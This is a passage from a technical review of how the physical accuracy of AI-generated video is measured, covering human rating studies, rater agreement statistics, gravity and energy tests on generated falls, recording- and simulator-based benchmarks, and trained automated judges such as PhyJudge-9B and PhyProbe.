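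The reverse also happened in one clip, where an extremely heavy tape dispenser correctly stayed where it was but the robot's hand passed straight through it. The annotator gave this clip the highest score for following the property and the lowest for plausibility, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

Members of the research team did the rating, with one final rating per clip, so nobody can check how much different raters would have agreed. Milkey and colleagues also point out that a low score for following the property can mean either that the clip contradicts the property or that the robot never does anything that would reveal it. The second is often more likely for MAGI's motionless robots.

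### Asking about one law at a time

If raters miss errors because nobody asks about them, more specific questions should help. Lin, Akbari and colleagues tried this on a large scale in *PhyGround* (May 2026). They made 2,000 clips with eight generators and recruited 459 annotators, including 35 graduate students who had taken university physics. For each clip, annotators answered three general questions, then rated the clip from 1 to 5 on two to four physical laws from a list of 13, which includes gravity, buoyancy and the direction of shadows.

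The researchers borrowed several precautions from experimental psychology. Annotators took a short training course with worked examples, watched on desktop computers, and rated only about 13 clips each so that they would not tire. They saw the clips in random order and did not know which generator had made them. Every prompt also stated the expected outcome. For instance, the researchers extended "A ball rolls across a table" to say that the ball reaches the edge and falls off, so a generator could not follow the prompt without showing the fall.

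After the rating, Lin and colleagues removed 107 annotators. The largest group had given the same score, or nearly the same score, to everything. Others gave every question about a clip the same answer, submitted their ratings too quickly, or never played the video. The researchers also treated annotators as suspicious if their scores differed from others' by nearly two points on average. They never removed anyone for disagreement alone, so an annotator who was the only one to notice a subtle error would not be excluded just for disagreeing.

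Asking separate questions about solid objects, liquids, and light showed differences that a single score would have hidden. Veo 3.1 and the larger version of Wan 2.2 tied for first overall at 3.28 out of 5, but Veo scored 3.65 on liquids against Wan's 3.18, and Wan scored slightly higher on solid objects. The average scores across all eight generators were 2.79 for solid objects, 3.08 for liquids, and 3.24 for light.

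The good score for light may be partly due to raters missing errors. People were less sensitive to errors in light in *Physion-Eval*, and they missed more than half of the wrong shadows in the experiment by Nightingale and colleagues. Generators could get the same score by rendering light well or by making mistakes that few people can see.

The wording of the questions also affects which errors annotators look for. For gravity, annotators rated how closely the motion of objects and liquids followed it, guided by a note that unsupported objects fall downward, projectiles follow curved paths and poured liquids descend. The ball in clip B passes these tests because it falls downward. The momentum question covered only whether objects left a collision in plausible directions and did not mention their speeds. An annotator could follow the instructions carefully and still give full marks to motion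 at the wrong rate.

Lin and colleagues also chose prompts whose outcome a viewer could check immediately, without expertise or frame-by-frame study. They left out people throwing, jumping or running, because the clip does not show how hard the person pushed and many outcomes could be correct. These choices make ratings of the remaining scenes more trustworthy, but they also exclude many of the cases in which the laboratory experiments found people to be poor judges. The study therefore can't show whether specific questions would help people judge those cases.

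### Do raters forgive the errors they see?

In *Physics Question Scene Graph*, Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026) had annotators rate 195 clips that Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1 generated from descriptions of the Physics-IQ experiments. The annotators scored each clip from 1 to 5 on whether the right objects were present, whether the right actions happened, whether the physics was realistic, and how good the clip was overall as an answer to the prompt. Because they scored physics and overall quality separately, the results give some evidence on how often a clip's other qualities outweigh its physics errors.

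The overall score correlated most strongly with the physics score (0.85), followed by the scores for actions (0.66) and objects (0.44). If raters had often overlooked bad physics because a video was good in other ways, the correlation with physics should have been weaker.

However, the study doesn't rule out such forgiveness in ordinary preference labels. All the prompts described physics experiments, the form reminded annotators about physics, and the guidelines told them to judge each clip as if a person had filmed it. Annotators never had to choose between an accurate clip and a prettier one. Conversely, a poor general impression of a clip may have lowered its physics score.

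Pothiraj and colleagues also had people answer many small yes-or-no questions about a sample of clips, such as whether a pillow visibly dents when a ball lands on it. The combined answers correlated more strongly with the overall ratings (0.80) than the average of three broad scores did (0.68). For physics alone, the combined answers correlated with the 1-to-5 rating at only 0.57, so the two methods measured somewhat different things. Neither result shows which method comes closer to correct physics, since both compare human opinions with each other.

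### Automated judges on the same clips

Several groups used their human ratings to test automated judges. *Physion-Eval* gave ten vision-language models the same task as its untrained viewers. The best J was 19.1% for third-person clips and 9.8% for first-person clips, well below the viewers' results. The models accepted almost everything. Gemini 3.0 Pro, for example, missed more than 74% of the third-person clips with visible glitches and more than 90% of the first-person ones.

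Showing the models more frames did not help much. On Kling's third-person clips, Gemini's J fell from 13.7% with one frame per second to 8.1% with ten. Letting two other models reason longer before answering added at most 2 percentage points. When models did report a fault, it was often not in the video. For a clip in which ice sprayed water and grew as it melted, Gemini 3.1 Pro instead described a problem with a shadow that was not there.

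The comparison favours people in one respect, because the researchers chose the clips for glitches that people can see. A judge that measured the speed of a fall might catch errors that every viewer missed, but it would have got no credit for doing so in this test. The ten models also date from early 2026 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

Lin and colleagues took a different approach and trained a judge on their annotators' scores. Their model, PhyJudge-9B, learned from the ratings of seven generators, and the researchers tested it on clips from the eighth, Veo 3.1. They compared the judge's average score on each question, $\bar{J}$, with the annotators' average, $\bar{H}$:

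$$\text{bias} = \frac{|\bar{J} - \bar{H}|}{\bar{H}}$$

PhyJudge-9B had a bias of 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. In one clip, a teapot turns in front of a mirror and its reflection correctly turns the other way. People gave the clip 4.4 on average and PhyJudge-9B gave it 4.6, but Gemini gave it 2.2 because it classified the reflection as wrong.

A judge with low bias can still be wrong about individual clips. Suppose people give three clips scores of 1, 3 and 5. A judge that gives all three a 3 has the same average and therefore zero bias, even though it scores the worst clip the same as the best.

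PhyJudge-9B also learns to miss what its annotators missed. Its instructions include a checklist that the annotators weren't shown, to keep their task simple. One item is whether a heavy object drifts down unrealistically slowly. But training rewards the judge for matching the scores of people who had no such reminder. If the annotators missed a slow fall and gave the clip a 5, the judge is rewarded for giving it a 5 too, even though its checklist covers slow falls.

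### How closely raters agree

Researchers usually defend human ratings by showing that different raters give similar answers. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that researchers observe, $D_o$, with the disagreement they would expect if the ratings had nothing to do with the clips, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Pothiraj and colleagues calculated alpha from a pilot study in which three students rated each of 50 clips. They also report an intraclass correlation, which estimates how reliable the average of the three ratings is:

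| Rating | Alpha | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.588 | 0.889 |
| Actions | 0.635 | 0.875 |
| Physics | 0.543 | 0.773 |
| Overall | 0.603 | 0.821 |

Physics came last on both measures. Its alpha of 0.543 means people disagreed 46% as much as expected by chance. Pothiraj and colleagues explain that ratings varied more when a clip broke physical laws, because people differed over how bad the result was. With only 50 clips, the small gap in alpha between physics and objects could be due to chance.

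Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MotionInsight*, report a higher alpha, an average of 0.742 over three questions. They trained 21 annotators, tested them on a trial task, and had three of them rate each of 6,879 clips. The questions were whether one named object in the clip kept its shape and identity, whether it moved smoothly, and whether its motion was physically plausible. Naming the object probably helped annotators avoid missing faults because they were watching something else. But two of the questions are not strictly about physics, so the average isn't directly comparable with the 0.543 for physics alone.

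Lin and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of clips made from the same prompt. Excluding ties, two annotators agreed on which clip had the better physics 74.5% of the time. Two independent raters would agree that often if each picked the more popular clip 85% of the time. The annotators also agreed closely on how the eight generators ranked on physics. Across repeated random splits of the annotators into two halves, the halves' rankings had an average correlation of 0.91.

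Large groups of annotators make such rankings more stable. Dropping a random 30% of the annotators shifted a generator's general scores by about 0.03 points, while keeping just 20 shifted them by about 0.2. In a ranking where third and fourth place are 0.2 points apart, a panel of 20 could easily put two generators in the wrong order.

### Why agreement does not show that raters are right

All of these figures measure how consistent the ratings are. Raters can be consistent because they all see what is in the clip or because they all miss the same thing.

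Suppose that a clip contains a physical error, that a share $p$ of raters notice it, and that everyone else calls the clip correct. Two raters chosen at random give the same answer with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$:

| Raters who notice the error | Two raters agree | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | wrong |
| 10% | 82% | wrong |
| 28% | 60% | wrong |
| 50% | 50% | undecided |
| 90% | 82% | right |
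| 100% | 100% | right |

Agreement is 82% whether 10% or 90% of raters notice an error. Training that raised the share who notice from 10% to 50% would make the raters much more accurate, but agreement would drop to 50%. A developer who judged the training by agreement would conclude that it had failed. The lower agreement on physics that Pothiraj and colleagues found could therefore be partly a good sign, if it arose because some raters spotted errors that others missed.

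Alpha corrects for chance agreement but not for mistakes that raters share. In a set of 100 clips, 50 might show an object vanishing and 50 might show a ball falling at half of Earth's gravity. If every rater rejects the first 50 and accepts the rest, alpha is 1 even though the raters are wrong about half of the clips.

Splitting the raters into halves has the same weakness. If nobody notices that a generator's objects fall too slowly, the generator loses no points in either half, and its rank is stable across the halves but wrong. Such shared mistakes are a realistic concern, because people's errors in the catching task by Smith and colleagues were smaller than in the drawing task but much more alike.

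Rules for combining ratings can make the problem worse. To keep their labels reliable, Zhan and colleagues recorded a cause for a fault only if all three annotators had selected it. If each annotator independently has a 90% chance of noticing a fault and choosing the right cause, that cause is recorded 73% of the time. The rate falls to about 13% if each annotator's chance is 50%, and to about 2% if it is 28%. A model trained on these causes would therefore receive few examples of subtle faults, for which training examples would help most.

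Ratings of real video offer a partial check on raters, because the motion in an unaltered recording is correct by definition. Zhan and colleagues had the same annotators rate real and generated clips, rather than assuming the real ones deserved full marks. For a set of difficult scenes, the real clips averaged 4.81 out of 5 for physical plausibility, while the nine generators averaged between 1.82 and 3.51. So mistaken expectations seldom led annotators to reject correct motion in everyday scenes with people, animals, vehicles and ordinary objects.

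This check has limits too. Real clips also have natural textures and lighting, so an annotator may recognise them as real and stop looking for physical errors. High scores for real clips show that raters accept correct motion, but not whether they would reject motion that is slightly wrong. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their labels as capturing whether motion looks realistic from human experience rather than whether it matches a physics calculation.

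Altered recordings could test for the other kind of mistake. A real two-metre drop played at 71% of its true speed has the same timing as clip B but keeps the original's natural picture. If raters who saw only the slowed version scored it as highly as other raters scored the original, that would show that they can't detect an error of that size in an ordinary rating task, however well they agreed with one another. Repeating the test at several speeds would give a detection threshold for raters under normal working conditions.

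## Checking generated video against physical laws, recordings and simulators

Human ratings include only the errors that people notice. Software that tracks the objects in a clip can find others if researchers know how the objects should have moved. Researchers can work out the expected motion from a physical law, a recording of a similar event or a computer simulation. Some researchers also had people rate the same clips, so human judgments can be compared with measured motion.

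### Timing a falling ball

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, measured gravity in clips from six image-to-video models. They rendered 75 scenes in which a sports ball hung between 0.5 and 4 metres above the ground, then gave each model the image and a prompt describing the ball dropping. Each model made four clips of every scene. Tracking software recorded when the ball reached the ground and almost stopped moving. The researchers knew each height $h$ because they had built the scenes, so they could use the landing time $t$ to calculate the effective gravity, $2h/t^2$.

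On Earth the result should be 9.81 metres per second squared. All six models were far below that:

| Model | Mean effective gravity | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 |
| Hunyuan | 1.97 | 1.15 |
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 |

The "5B" in a name means that the model has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

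An object takes 0.64 seconds to fall two metres on Earth. It would take 1.49 seconds at 1.81 m/s², the average gravitational acceleration in Wan 5B's videos, which is only slightly more than the Moon's. The fall in clip B takes 0.9 seconds, which is also too slow, but by much less.

Most of the clips lasted two seconds, so a ball dropped from four metres lands by the end of the clip only if its effective gravity is at least 2 m/s². If clips of slower balls are left out of the results, the average effective gravity is too high.

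### A slow fall or a large scene

A generated clip has no reliable scale or clock. A fall of 1.49 seconds would be correct from a height of 10.9 metres, so Wan 5B's gravity would be right if everything in the scene were 5.4 times as large as it looks, which would make a basketball 1.3 metres across. The fall would also be correct if the clip were in slow motion, at 43% of true speed. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest that slow-motion footage in the training data may be one reason for the slow falls.

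They tested both explanations. To specify the scale, they stated the height of the drop, the size of the ball and the position of the camera in the prompt. Wan 5B's average rose slightly, to 2.06, but Veo 3's fell to 1.63 and Cosmos 2B's to 1.25. To test for slow motion, they estimated each model's average slowdown from 30 of the scenes, then sped up its clips of the other 45 by that factor. Wan 5B's corrected average was 10.24, close to the Earth's gravity, but the individual falls ranged from 1.8 to 49. A constant slow-motion effect would have left much less variation.

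A second ball removes the need to know the scale or the frame rate. If two balls fall from rest at heights $h_1$ and $h_2$ under the same gravity $g$, then $h_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}g t_1^2$ and $h_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}g t_2^2$. Dividing one equation by the other cancels $g$:

$$\frac{t_1^2}{t_2^2} = \frac{h_1}{h_2}$$

For example, balls dropped from 0.5 and 2 metres land after 0.32 and 0.64 seconds on Earth, and after 0.74 and 1.49 seconds where gravity is 1.81 m/s². The higher ball takes twice as long in both cases because it falls four times as far. A scale error changes both heights by the same factor, and slow motion changes both times by the same factor, so neither affects the ratios.

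Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested models on 50 scenes they had made with two identical balls, and all the models deviated from the correct ratio. They also compared how long the two balls took to fall the same distance from their starting points. In Veo 3's clips, the higher ball took 6.7 frames longer on average, or about 0.28 seconds. In Wan 5B's clips, it took 4.2 frames less. Identical balls in the same clip therefore often fell under different gravity, which no choice of scale or frame rate can explain.

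However, a clip passes the two-ball test if both balls fall equally slowly. If clip B had a second ball that also fell at half Earth's gravity, the ratio would be correct. The test can show that gravity within a clip is inconsistent, but not that it is too weak.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, used a different scale-free test on eight models, most of them newer. They checked whether the distance a ball had fallen grew with the square of the time, as it does under any constant gravity. The free-fall clips scored 26.6 out of 100 on average, including up to 15 points for keeping the ball visible and continuous. Without those points, the physics score is between 14 and 17 out of 100. So these models also have trouble making a ball accelerate steadily. The score can't be used to tell how large the errors were, because it depends on how harshly the researchers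 penalized them.

### What model size and 100 training clips changed

Videos from Cosmos 14B showed weaker gravity than those from Cosmos 2B, by both mean and median. The result for Wan is less clear, because the larger model had a slightly lower median but a higher mean, which a few extremely fast falls had raised. These results give no sign that larger models reproduce gravity better, though two pairs of models are too few to show that they do worse.

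A little targeted training helped much more. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an existing model, on 100 rendered clips of a single ball falling correctly. Training took about six hours on two processors. The adapter raised average gravity in Wan 5B's videos from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², which shortens a two-metre drop to 0.79 seconds. Individual clips still ranged from 1.2 to 16.6 m/s².

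The benefit extended to scenes the adapter had not seen in training. When two balls fell the same distance, the average difference in their fall times shrank from 4.2 frames to about one. The adapter also brought Wan 5B's clips somewhat closer to 361 real videos of objects falling onto cluttered surfaces.

So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model gravity from scratch. Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that Wan 5B could already generate faster falls but weighted what it had learned incorrectly. They also suggest that tuning on human feedback favours attractive clips over correct ones. Their experiments don't test this suggestion because they don't compare the same model before and after preference tuning.

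### Checking energy and momentum

Different kinds of motion have to be checked against different laws. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Morpheus, a set of tests based on about 130 filmed experiments with falling, rolling, sliding, swinging and colliding objects. A model receives one or more frames of an experiment and generates a continuation. Software then tracks the centre of each object and calculates its speed and acceleration from the changes in position.

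One score measures how steady certain quantities remain. For a ball falling without air resistance, one such quantity is its energy divided by its mass:

$$\frac{E}{m} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v_x^2 + v_y^2\right) + g y$$

Here $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the horizontal and vertical speeds, and $y$ is the height. A ball at rest two metres up has 19.6 joules of energy per kilogram, all from its height. Halfway down, it should have 9.8 from its height and 9.8 from its motion. The more the total varies during the clip, the lower the score.

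A ball hanging motionless in the air would also have constant energy, so Tragoudaras and colleagues discard clips in which almost nothing moves. They also discard clips in which an object vanishes or the number of objects changes.

Another score measures how well the tracked path fits the equation of motion. A small neural network fits a path that stays close to the tracked positions and obeys the equation. Real recordings scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on this measure and at least 0.90 on the one for constant quantities. The best model had a combined score of 0.66. It was a version of Wan 2.1 that received the first and last frames, so it only had to fill in the motion between them.

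The fit to the equation doesn't depend on scale, so a ball that falls too slowly but accelerates steadily can still score well. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also tested a Wan model that received the first and last frames, and the average gravity in its videos was only 0.58 m/s². At that acceleration, a two-metre drop would take 2.6 seconds. Giving a model the first and last frames may therefore help it get the shape of the path right, but not the speed.

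### Comparing clips with recordings

Many events are too complicated for a simple equation, but researchers can film them. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) presents Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 filmed scenarios, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Fixed cameras recorded each scenario twice from three angles. A model receives the first three seconds of a recording, or only the last frame of that clip, and generates the next five seconds.

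The comparison starts by marking the pixels where something moves. Three of the four measures use intersection over union, which divides the area that moves in both videos by the area that moves in at least one of them. It is 1 if the areas match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. The measures differ in how they treat time:

- Spatial overlap compares where anything moved at any point in the clip.
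- Spatiotemporal overlap makes the comparison frame by frame, so the timing matters too.
- Weighted spatial overlap also counts how much movement there was in each place.
- Mean squared error compares the colours of the pixels directly.

Clip B shows why one measure is not enough. If the recording shows a correct two-metre drop along the same path, spatial overlap is perfect even though clip B's ball falls too slowly. Weighted spatial overlap is only about 0.71, because the slow ball spends 1.41 times as long at each height. In a frame-by-frame comparison, a basketball in clip B would stop overlapping with the real one after about 0.3 seconds.

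Unlike some human ratings, the overlap measures don't favour stillness, because a motionless clip scores zero on all three.

Motamed and colleagues scale the combined result so that the second recording of each experiment would score 100%. The best score in their study was 29.5%, for a version of Google's VideoPoet that took several frames as input. OpenAI's first Sora scored lowest, at 10.0%, although its clips were the hardest for the language model Gemini to distinguish from real ones. Sora's score was low partly because it often cut to another shot, which ruins the overlap without necessarily breaking a physical law.

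Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and scores have roughly doubled since. In June 2026, *Cosmos 3* reported 43.8% when its largest model started from one frame and 59.7% when it started from video. Generating several clips and using another model to select one raised these scores to 48.9% and 63.4%. *Off-Manifold Refinement* (2026) lists three cases where choosing among four clips added just over 5 points, and notes that extra attempts can help because the benchmark measures overlap with one recorded motion.

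Some of the original errors came from the benchmark itself. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that about 35% of the prompts were unclear or wrong, and that 30% of the videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected both problems and gave every scene equal weight. The changes reversed the order of 4 of the 15 pairs among six models, and Wan 2.2 fell from first to third. *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026) uses the corrected version.

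The corrections don't remove the main objection to this method, that several outcomes can be correct. A still frame of a ball in mid-air doesn't show how fast it is moving, so a model can generate a valid throw that lands somewhere else. Tragoudaras and colleagues compared pairs of real recordings with slightly different starting conditions. Spatiotemporal overlap was only 0.010 for thrown objects and 0.021 for collisions, although every video showed real physics.

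That test is harsher than Physics-IQ, where the experimenters kept the conditions the same and the two recordings had an average overlap of 0.535. A model given three seconds of video can also infer how fast things are moving. The objection is therefore strongest when a model starts from a single frame.

### Comparing clips with simulations

A simulator can produce several correct outcomes for the same picture. In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) used a game engine to render objects that roll off an edge, collide, or pass behind something and reappear. They made three versions of each scene with different physical settings and compared each generated clip with the version it matched best. This makes it less likely that a correct clip loses points, although three versions can't cover every valid outcome.

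A simulator also lets researchers change one thing at a time, such as the camera position or the colour of an object. Neither change affects how the object moves, so a model that has learned how objects move should do equally well on every version. But moving the camera considerably changed the quality of every model's clips. For MAGI-1 and CogVideoX 1.5, changing an object's colour made at least as much difference as generating the clip again from new random noise. This suggests that the models rely partly on how a scene looks when they predict its motion.

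A clip counted as a success only if it passed every check, including those for stable objects, a steady background and motion similar to the simulation. The best model, MiniMax-H3, succeeded 36% of the time. These rates depend partly on judgment, because a vision-language model decided whether each event was plausible and Begiristain and colleagues used human ratings to set the pass marks.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a much wider range of events in *PhysInOne*, with 153,810 scenes covering 71 phenomena, including buoyancy, reflection and magnetic attraction. They score a generated clip by comparing it with a simulation that has the same first frame and description. They use a Fourier transform to break each video down into patterns of different frequencies, then compare the strength of those patterns. This avoids matching the two videos pixel by pixel, but makes a low score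 harder to trace to a particular physical error.

### Failed tracking and narrow scenes

Small tracking errors have little effect on the total score, which changed by no more than 3% when Tragoudaras and colleagues added random jitter to their tracks or removed up to a fifth of the points. Clips with nothing usable to track, such as one in which the ball splits in two, are a bigger problem. The researchers discarded more than 45% of the clips from two of the models, PyramidalFlow and LTX-Video, often because the object never moved.

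If researchers leave out clips in which objects vanish, a model that often produces them looks better than it is. Scoring those clips zero means the score no longer separates bad physics from missing objects. Gao and colleagues give a clip no points for physics if it fails a continuity check, and only 56.9% of the clips in their hardest tasks passed, so a low score on those tasks could mean that an object moved wrongly or that it disappeared. *Principia* (2026), which also tests relations between measurements within a single clip, doesn't automatically separate these two failures either.

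Tracking can also produce false readings. Thozhiyoor and colleagues checked by hand every fall with a measured gravity above 50 and removed those the software had tracked wrongly. This check would have missed tracking errors that made a fall look too slow.

Researchers use simple scenes so that they can measure the motion. The falling balls were in full view of a fixed camera, Morpheus covers only short clips of rigid objects, and *Principia* excludes liquids and soft materials. Gao and colleagues cover a wider range, with 40 tasks that include melting ice, magnets and flowing sand, but each task needs a specially designed first frame. None of these methods could check the motion of a dog shaking itself dry or a crowd leaving a stadium. For most clips that people ask for, human judgment is still easier to get than a measurement.

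Performance in one simple scene is also a poor guide to performance in another. In tests by Gao and colleagues, all eight models scored at least 93 out of 100 when water had to settle at the same level in connected containers, but none scored above 26 for a collision between two equal masses.

### Whether people and measurements agree

Several of the studies compared their measurements with human judgments:

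| Study | Human judgments | Agreement with the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Motamed and colleagues | 100 choices between clips from two models | People chose the higher-scoring model 67 times |
| Tragoudaras and colleagues | Three people rated 42 clips | Rank correlation of 0.71 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Average ratings for ten versions of three models | Rank correlation of 0.52, calculated from the published averages |
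| Gao and colleagues | Ten annotators rated 320 clips | Same order for 52% of pairs, compared with 57% between people |

For Physics-IQ, five computer science students chose which of two clips looked more physically plausible. They almost always picked a real video over a generated one. When both clips were generated, they preferred the higher-scoring model by 22 to 3, 19 to 6 and 16 to 9 in three comparisons, and the lower-scoring one by 15 to 10 in the fourth. The 16 to 9 and 15 to 10 results could easily be due to chance.

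The researchers also blurred all the clips so that sharpness would not influence the choice. The blurring makes the study a better test of how people judge motion, but a poor guide to ordinary preference labels, where a sharper picture can outweigh a physical error.

Agreement in Gao and colleagues' study looks low partly because the annotators and the software also had to agree on ties. Two people agreed only slightly more often than a person and the software did. Closer agreement would not prove that the measurements are better, because a measurement that detects errors people can't see should sometimes differ from their judgments.

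Cases where motion scores and human ratings disagree can therefore be more informative than the averages. After one version of Stable Video Diffusion (SVD) was trained on simulated videos, its motion score rose from 2.75 to 3.15, but its human rating barely changed, from 6.09 to 6.08. Raters may not have noticed the improvement, or the motion score may have reflected changes that have little to do with physics. For Wan 2.2, training raised both the motion score, from 2.04 to 2.98, and the human rating, from 2.26 to 5.95.

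Comparisons between different models were less consistent. CogVideoX's motion score of 2.88 was slightly higher than the original SVD's, but its human rating of 2.98 was less than half of SVD's. Zhou and colleagues describe the human ratings as highly correlated with their measure, which seems too strong for a rank correlation of 0.52 across ten versions.

Begiristain and colleagues had three people rate each of 540 clips, and the ratings correlated positively with the measurements overall. But raters scored the motion of Cosmos 2.5's 14B version slightly higher than the 2B version's, although the 14B version succeeded less often. Much of the 14B version's disadvantage came from unstable backgrounds, so the raters were not necessarily wrong about the motion.

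### Whether viewers notice slow falls

None of these studies tested whether viewers notice when a generated ball falls too slowly. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suppose that slow falls look plausible, but they did not show their clips to viewers. Gao and colleagues' annotators rated some free-fall clips, but the published agreement figures combine all 40 tasks.

At Wan 5B's average gravity, a ball falls 57% too slowly. Based on the threshold for slow collisions, which suggested that about 30% of viewers would notice the slow fall in clip B, a rough estimate is that 76% would notice this one. That is far more than the 28% needed for labels to favour the correct clip, so labels could help to correct falls this slow. They may still fail if raters take the clip for slow motion or forgive the error because the picture is attractive.

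With the adapter, the ball is about 19% too slow, and by the same estimate about 15% of viewers would notice. That share drops below 28% once gravity reaches roughly half of Earth's. These figures combine a threshold for a different kind of motion with an invented example, so the exact point at which labels stop helping is uncertain. But if the pattern holds, preference labels could correct the slowest falls and then stop helping, or start favouring the slower clip, well before gravity reaches the correct value.

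## Automated judges trained on human ratings

Tuning a generator can require scores for far more clips than people can rate, so developers usually use a model that imitates human ratings. General vision-language models are a poor substitute for human raters, since those tested in *Physion-Eval* missed most of the glitches that people had seen. Developers therefore train judges on human ratings, as Lin and colleagues did with PhyJudge-9B. Those ratings include the raters' mistakes, and the judge makes further errors when it predicts them.

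### Two sets of ratings

*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of clips showing 197 actions, such as juggling and pole vaulting. Three crowd workers rated each clip, from a pool of twelve who had passed a qualifying test. They scored physics from 1 to 5 without seeing the prompt, so a clip did not lose points for showing the wrong scene. They also checked each clip against three specific rules, such as whether a struck ball moves, and could report other violations. They agreed with one another 75 to 80% of the time.

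The researchers then trained a judge with 7 billion parameters on about 50,000 annotations, starting from the judge in *VideoPhy* (2024), an earlier project by several of the same people. Three workers each gave five answers about each of 3,350 clips, and only one of the five was the overall physics score. Averaging the workers' scores for each clip left 3,350 physics scores for training.

On new prompts, the judge's physics scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the workers' scores, compared with 0.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge's scores thus account for about 14% of the variation in the workers' scores, though some of the rest is disagreement among the workers. The judge did better on narrow questions, matching the workers' majority answer on 79% of the rules.

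The workers reported violations of fewer than 20% of the rules on reflection, but about 40% of those on conservation of mass or momentum. Video models may be good at reflections, or the workers may have missed some errors, as people did in the experiments by Nightingale and colleagues.

*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger set of 27,168 clips and a looser definition of physics. Fifteen trained annotators scored each clip's visual quality, match with the prompt, and physical and common-sense consistency. Their instructions for judging consistency were to look for abrupt changes, distortions and "anything weird and abnormal". Flickering textures could therefore count against a clip's physics, as in *Physion-Eval*.

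Some of the final scores were only partly human. Annotators wrote short comments, which the language model Claude 4 Sonnet expanded into explanations. The model also scored the clips without seeing the human scores. If the two scores differed by two points, the researchers averaged them, and if they differed by more, the model tried again. Of 14,853 scores counted, about 14% differed by exactly two points. Another model then edited the explanations to fit the final scores, for instance by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur". A judge trained on this material can give fluent reasons for a score it reached in some other way.

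The judge first learned to imitate the explanations and scores, then trained further with GRPO. It received full reward for matching all three scores, partial reward for near misses, and none if any score was off by two or more. It matched the physics score exactly for 39% of test clips, compared with 50% for visual quality. The previous version had also matched 39% of the physics scores, although the correlation with human scores rose from 0.47 to 0.53. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the judge still struggles with physics. They also used it to choose the best of five clips, a use in which its errors can affect what viewers see.

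### A small scorer on a large video encoder

*PhyProbe* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA, the University of Waterloo and the Vector Institute, starts from the premise that human ratings are an unreliable measure of physics. It argues that people notice only obvious errors (citing Nightingale and colleagues), that their standards drift as generators improve, and that they mark clips down for physics when the real problem is poor picture quality.

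The evidence for this last claim is mixed. In Bansal and colleagues' data, physics ratings correlated only weakly (0.09) with an automatic aesthetics score and hardly at all with a measure of motion. But the aesthetics score measures how attractive the frames are, and an attractive clip can still have flickering textures or melting edges. The workers' physics ratings may therefore still have reflected rendering faults.

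PhyProbe uses a frozen encoder with 2 billion parameters, already trained on other visual data, to turn the frames into numerical features. A small scoring head with about 1 million parameters receives the mean, standard deviation and maximum of each feature over 48 frames and outputs a score from 0 for no violation to 1 for a severe one. These statistics don't depend on the order of the frames, so any information about order has to be in the features already.

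Training adjusts only the scoring head, and combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mag}} + 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$$

The ranking loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of clips, so that the clip with worse physics gets the higher violation score. The regression loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mag}}$, pulls scores towards human ratings where they exist. The calibration loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$, fixes the ends of the scale by pulling the scores of real videos towards 0 and those of clips with clear failures towards 1. The training set has about 371,000 pairs from seven sources, including the ratings behind *VideoPhy-2* and *VideoScore2*.

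The developers converted human ratings to the new scale unevenly. A physics rating of 5 becomes 0, a 4 becomes 0.5, and a 1 becomes 1. The wide gap between 0 and 0.5 leaves room for errors too small for people to notice, but the human ratings provide no examples of clips scored within it. If raters miss the slow fall in clip B and give it a 5, its target is 0, the same as for a real recording. The developers say scores between 0 and 0.5 are unvalidated. They also acknowledge that PhyProbe learns how far a person would perceive physical laws to be violated, which is physical plausibility rather than correctness.

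### Telling real from generated, and good from bad

The developers tested PhyProbe on pairs of clips and counted how often it gave the lower violation score to the right one. For pairs of generated clips, human ratings decided which one was right:

| Pairs | PhyProbe | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Real and generated, same first frame | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Real and generated, unrelated scenes | 98.9% | 86.2% |
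| Both generated, from the *VideoScore2* ratings | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| Both generated, same prompt, from the *VideoPhy-2* ratings | 66.1% | 70.5% |

The near-perfect results for real videos are weak evidence that a judge can assess physics, because it can recognise generated footage by its textures without assessing the physics. An experiment in *PhyProbe* suggests that this partly explains the results. Removing the loss that fixes the ends of the scale lowered accuracy on unrelated real and generated clips from 98.9% to 68.7%, but raised accuracy on generated pairs from the *VideoScore2* ratings from 75.2% to 79.3%. Correlations with human scores also rose in both sets of ratings. Training PhyProbe to score real footage at 0 therefore helped it separate real from generated clips, but made it slightly worse at reproducing people's judgments of generated ones.

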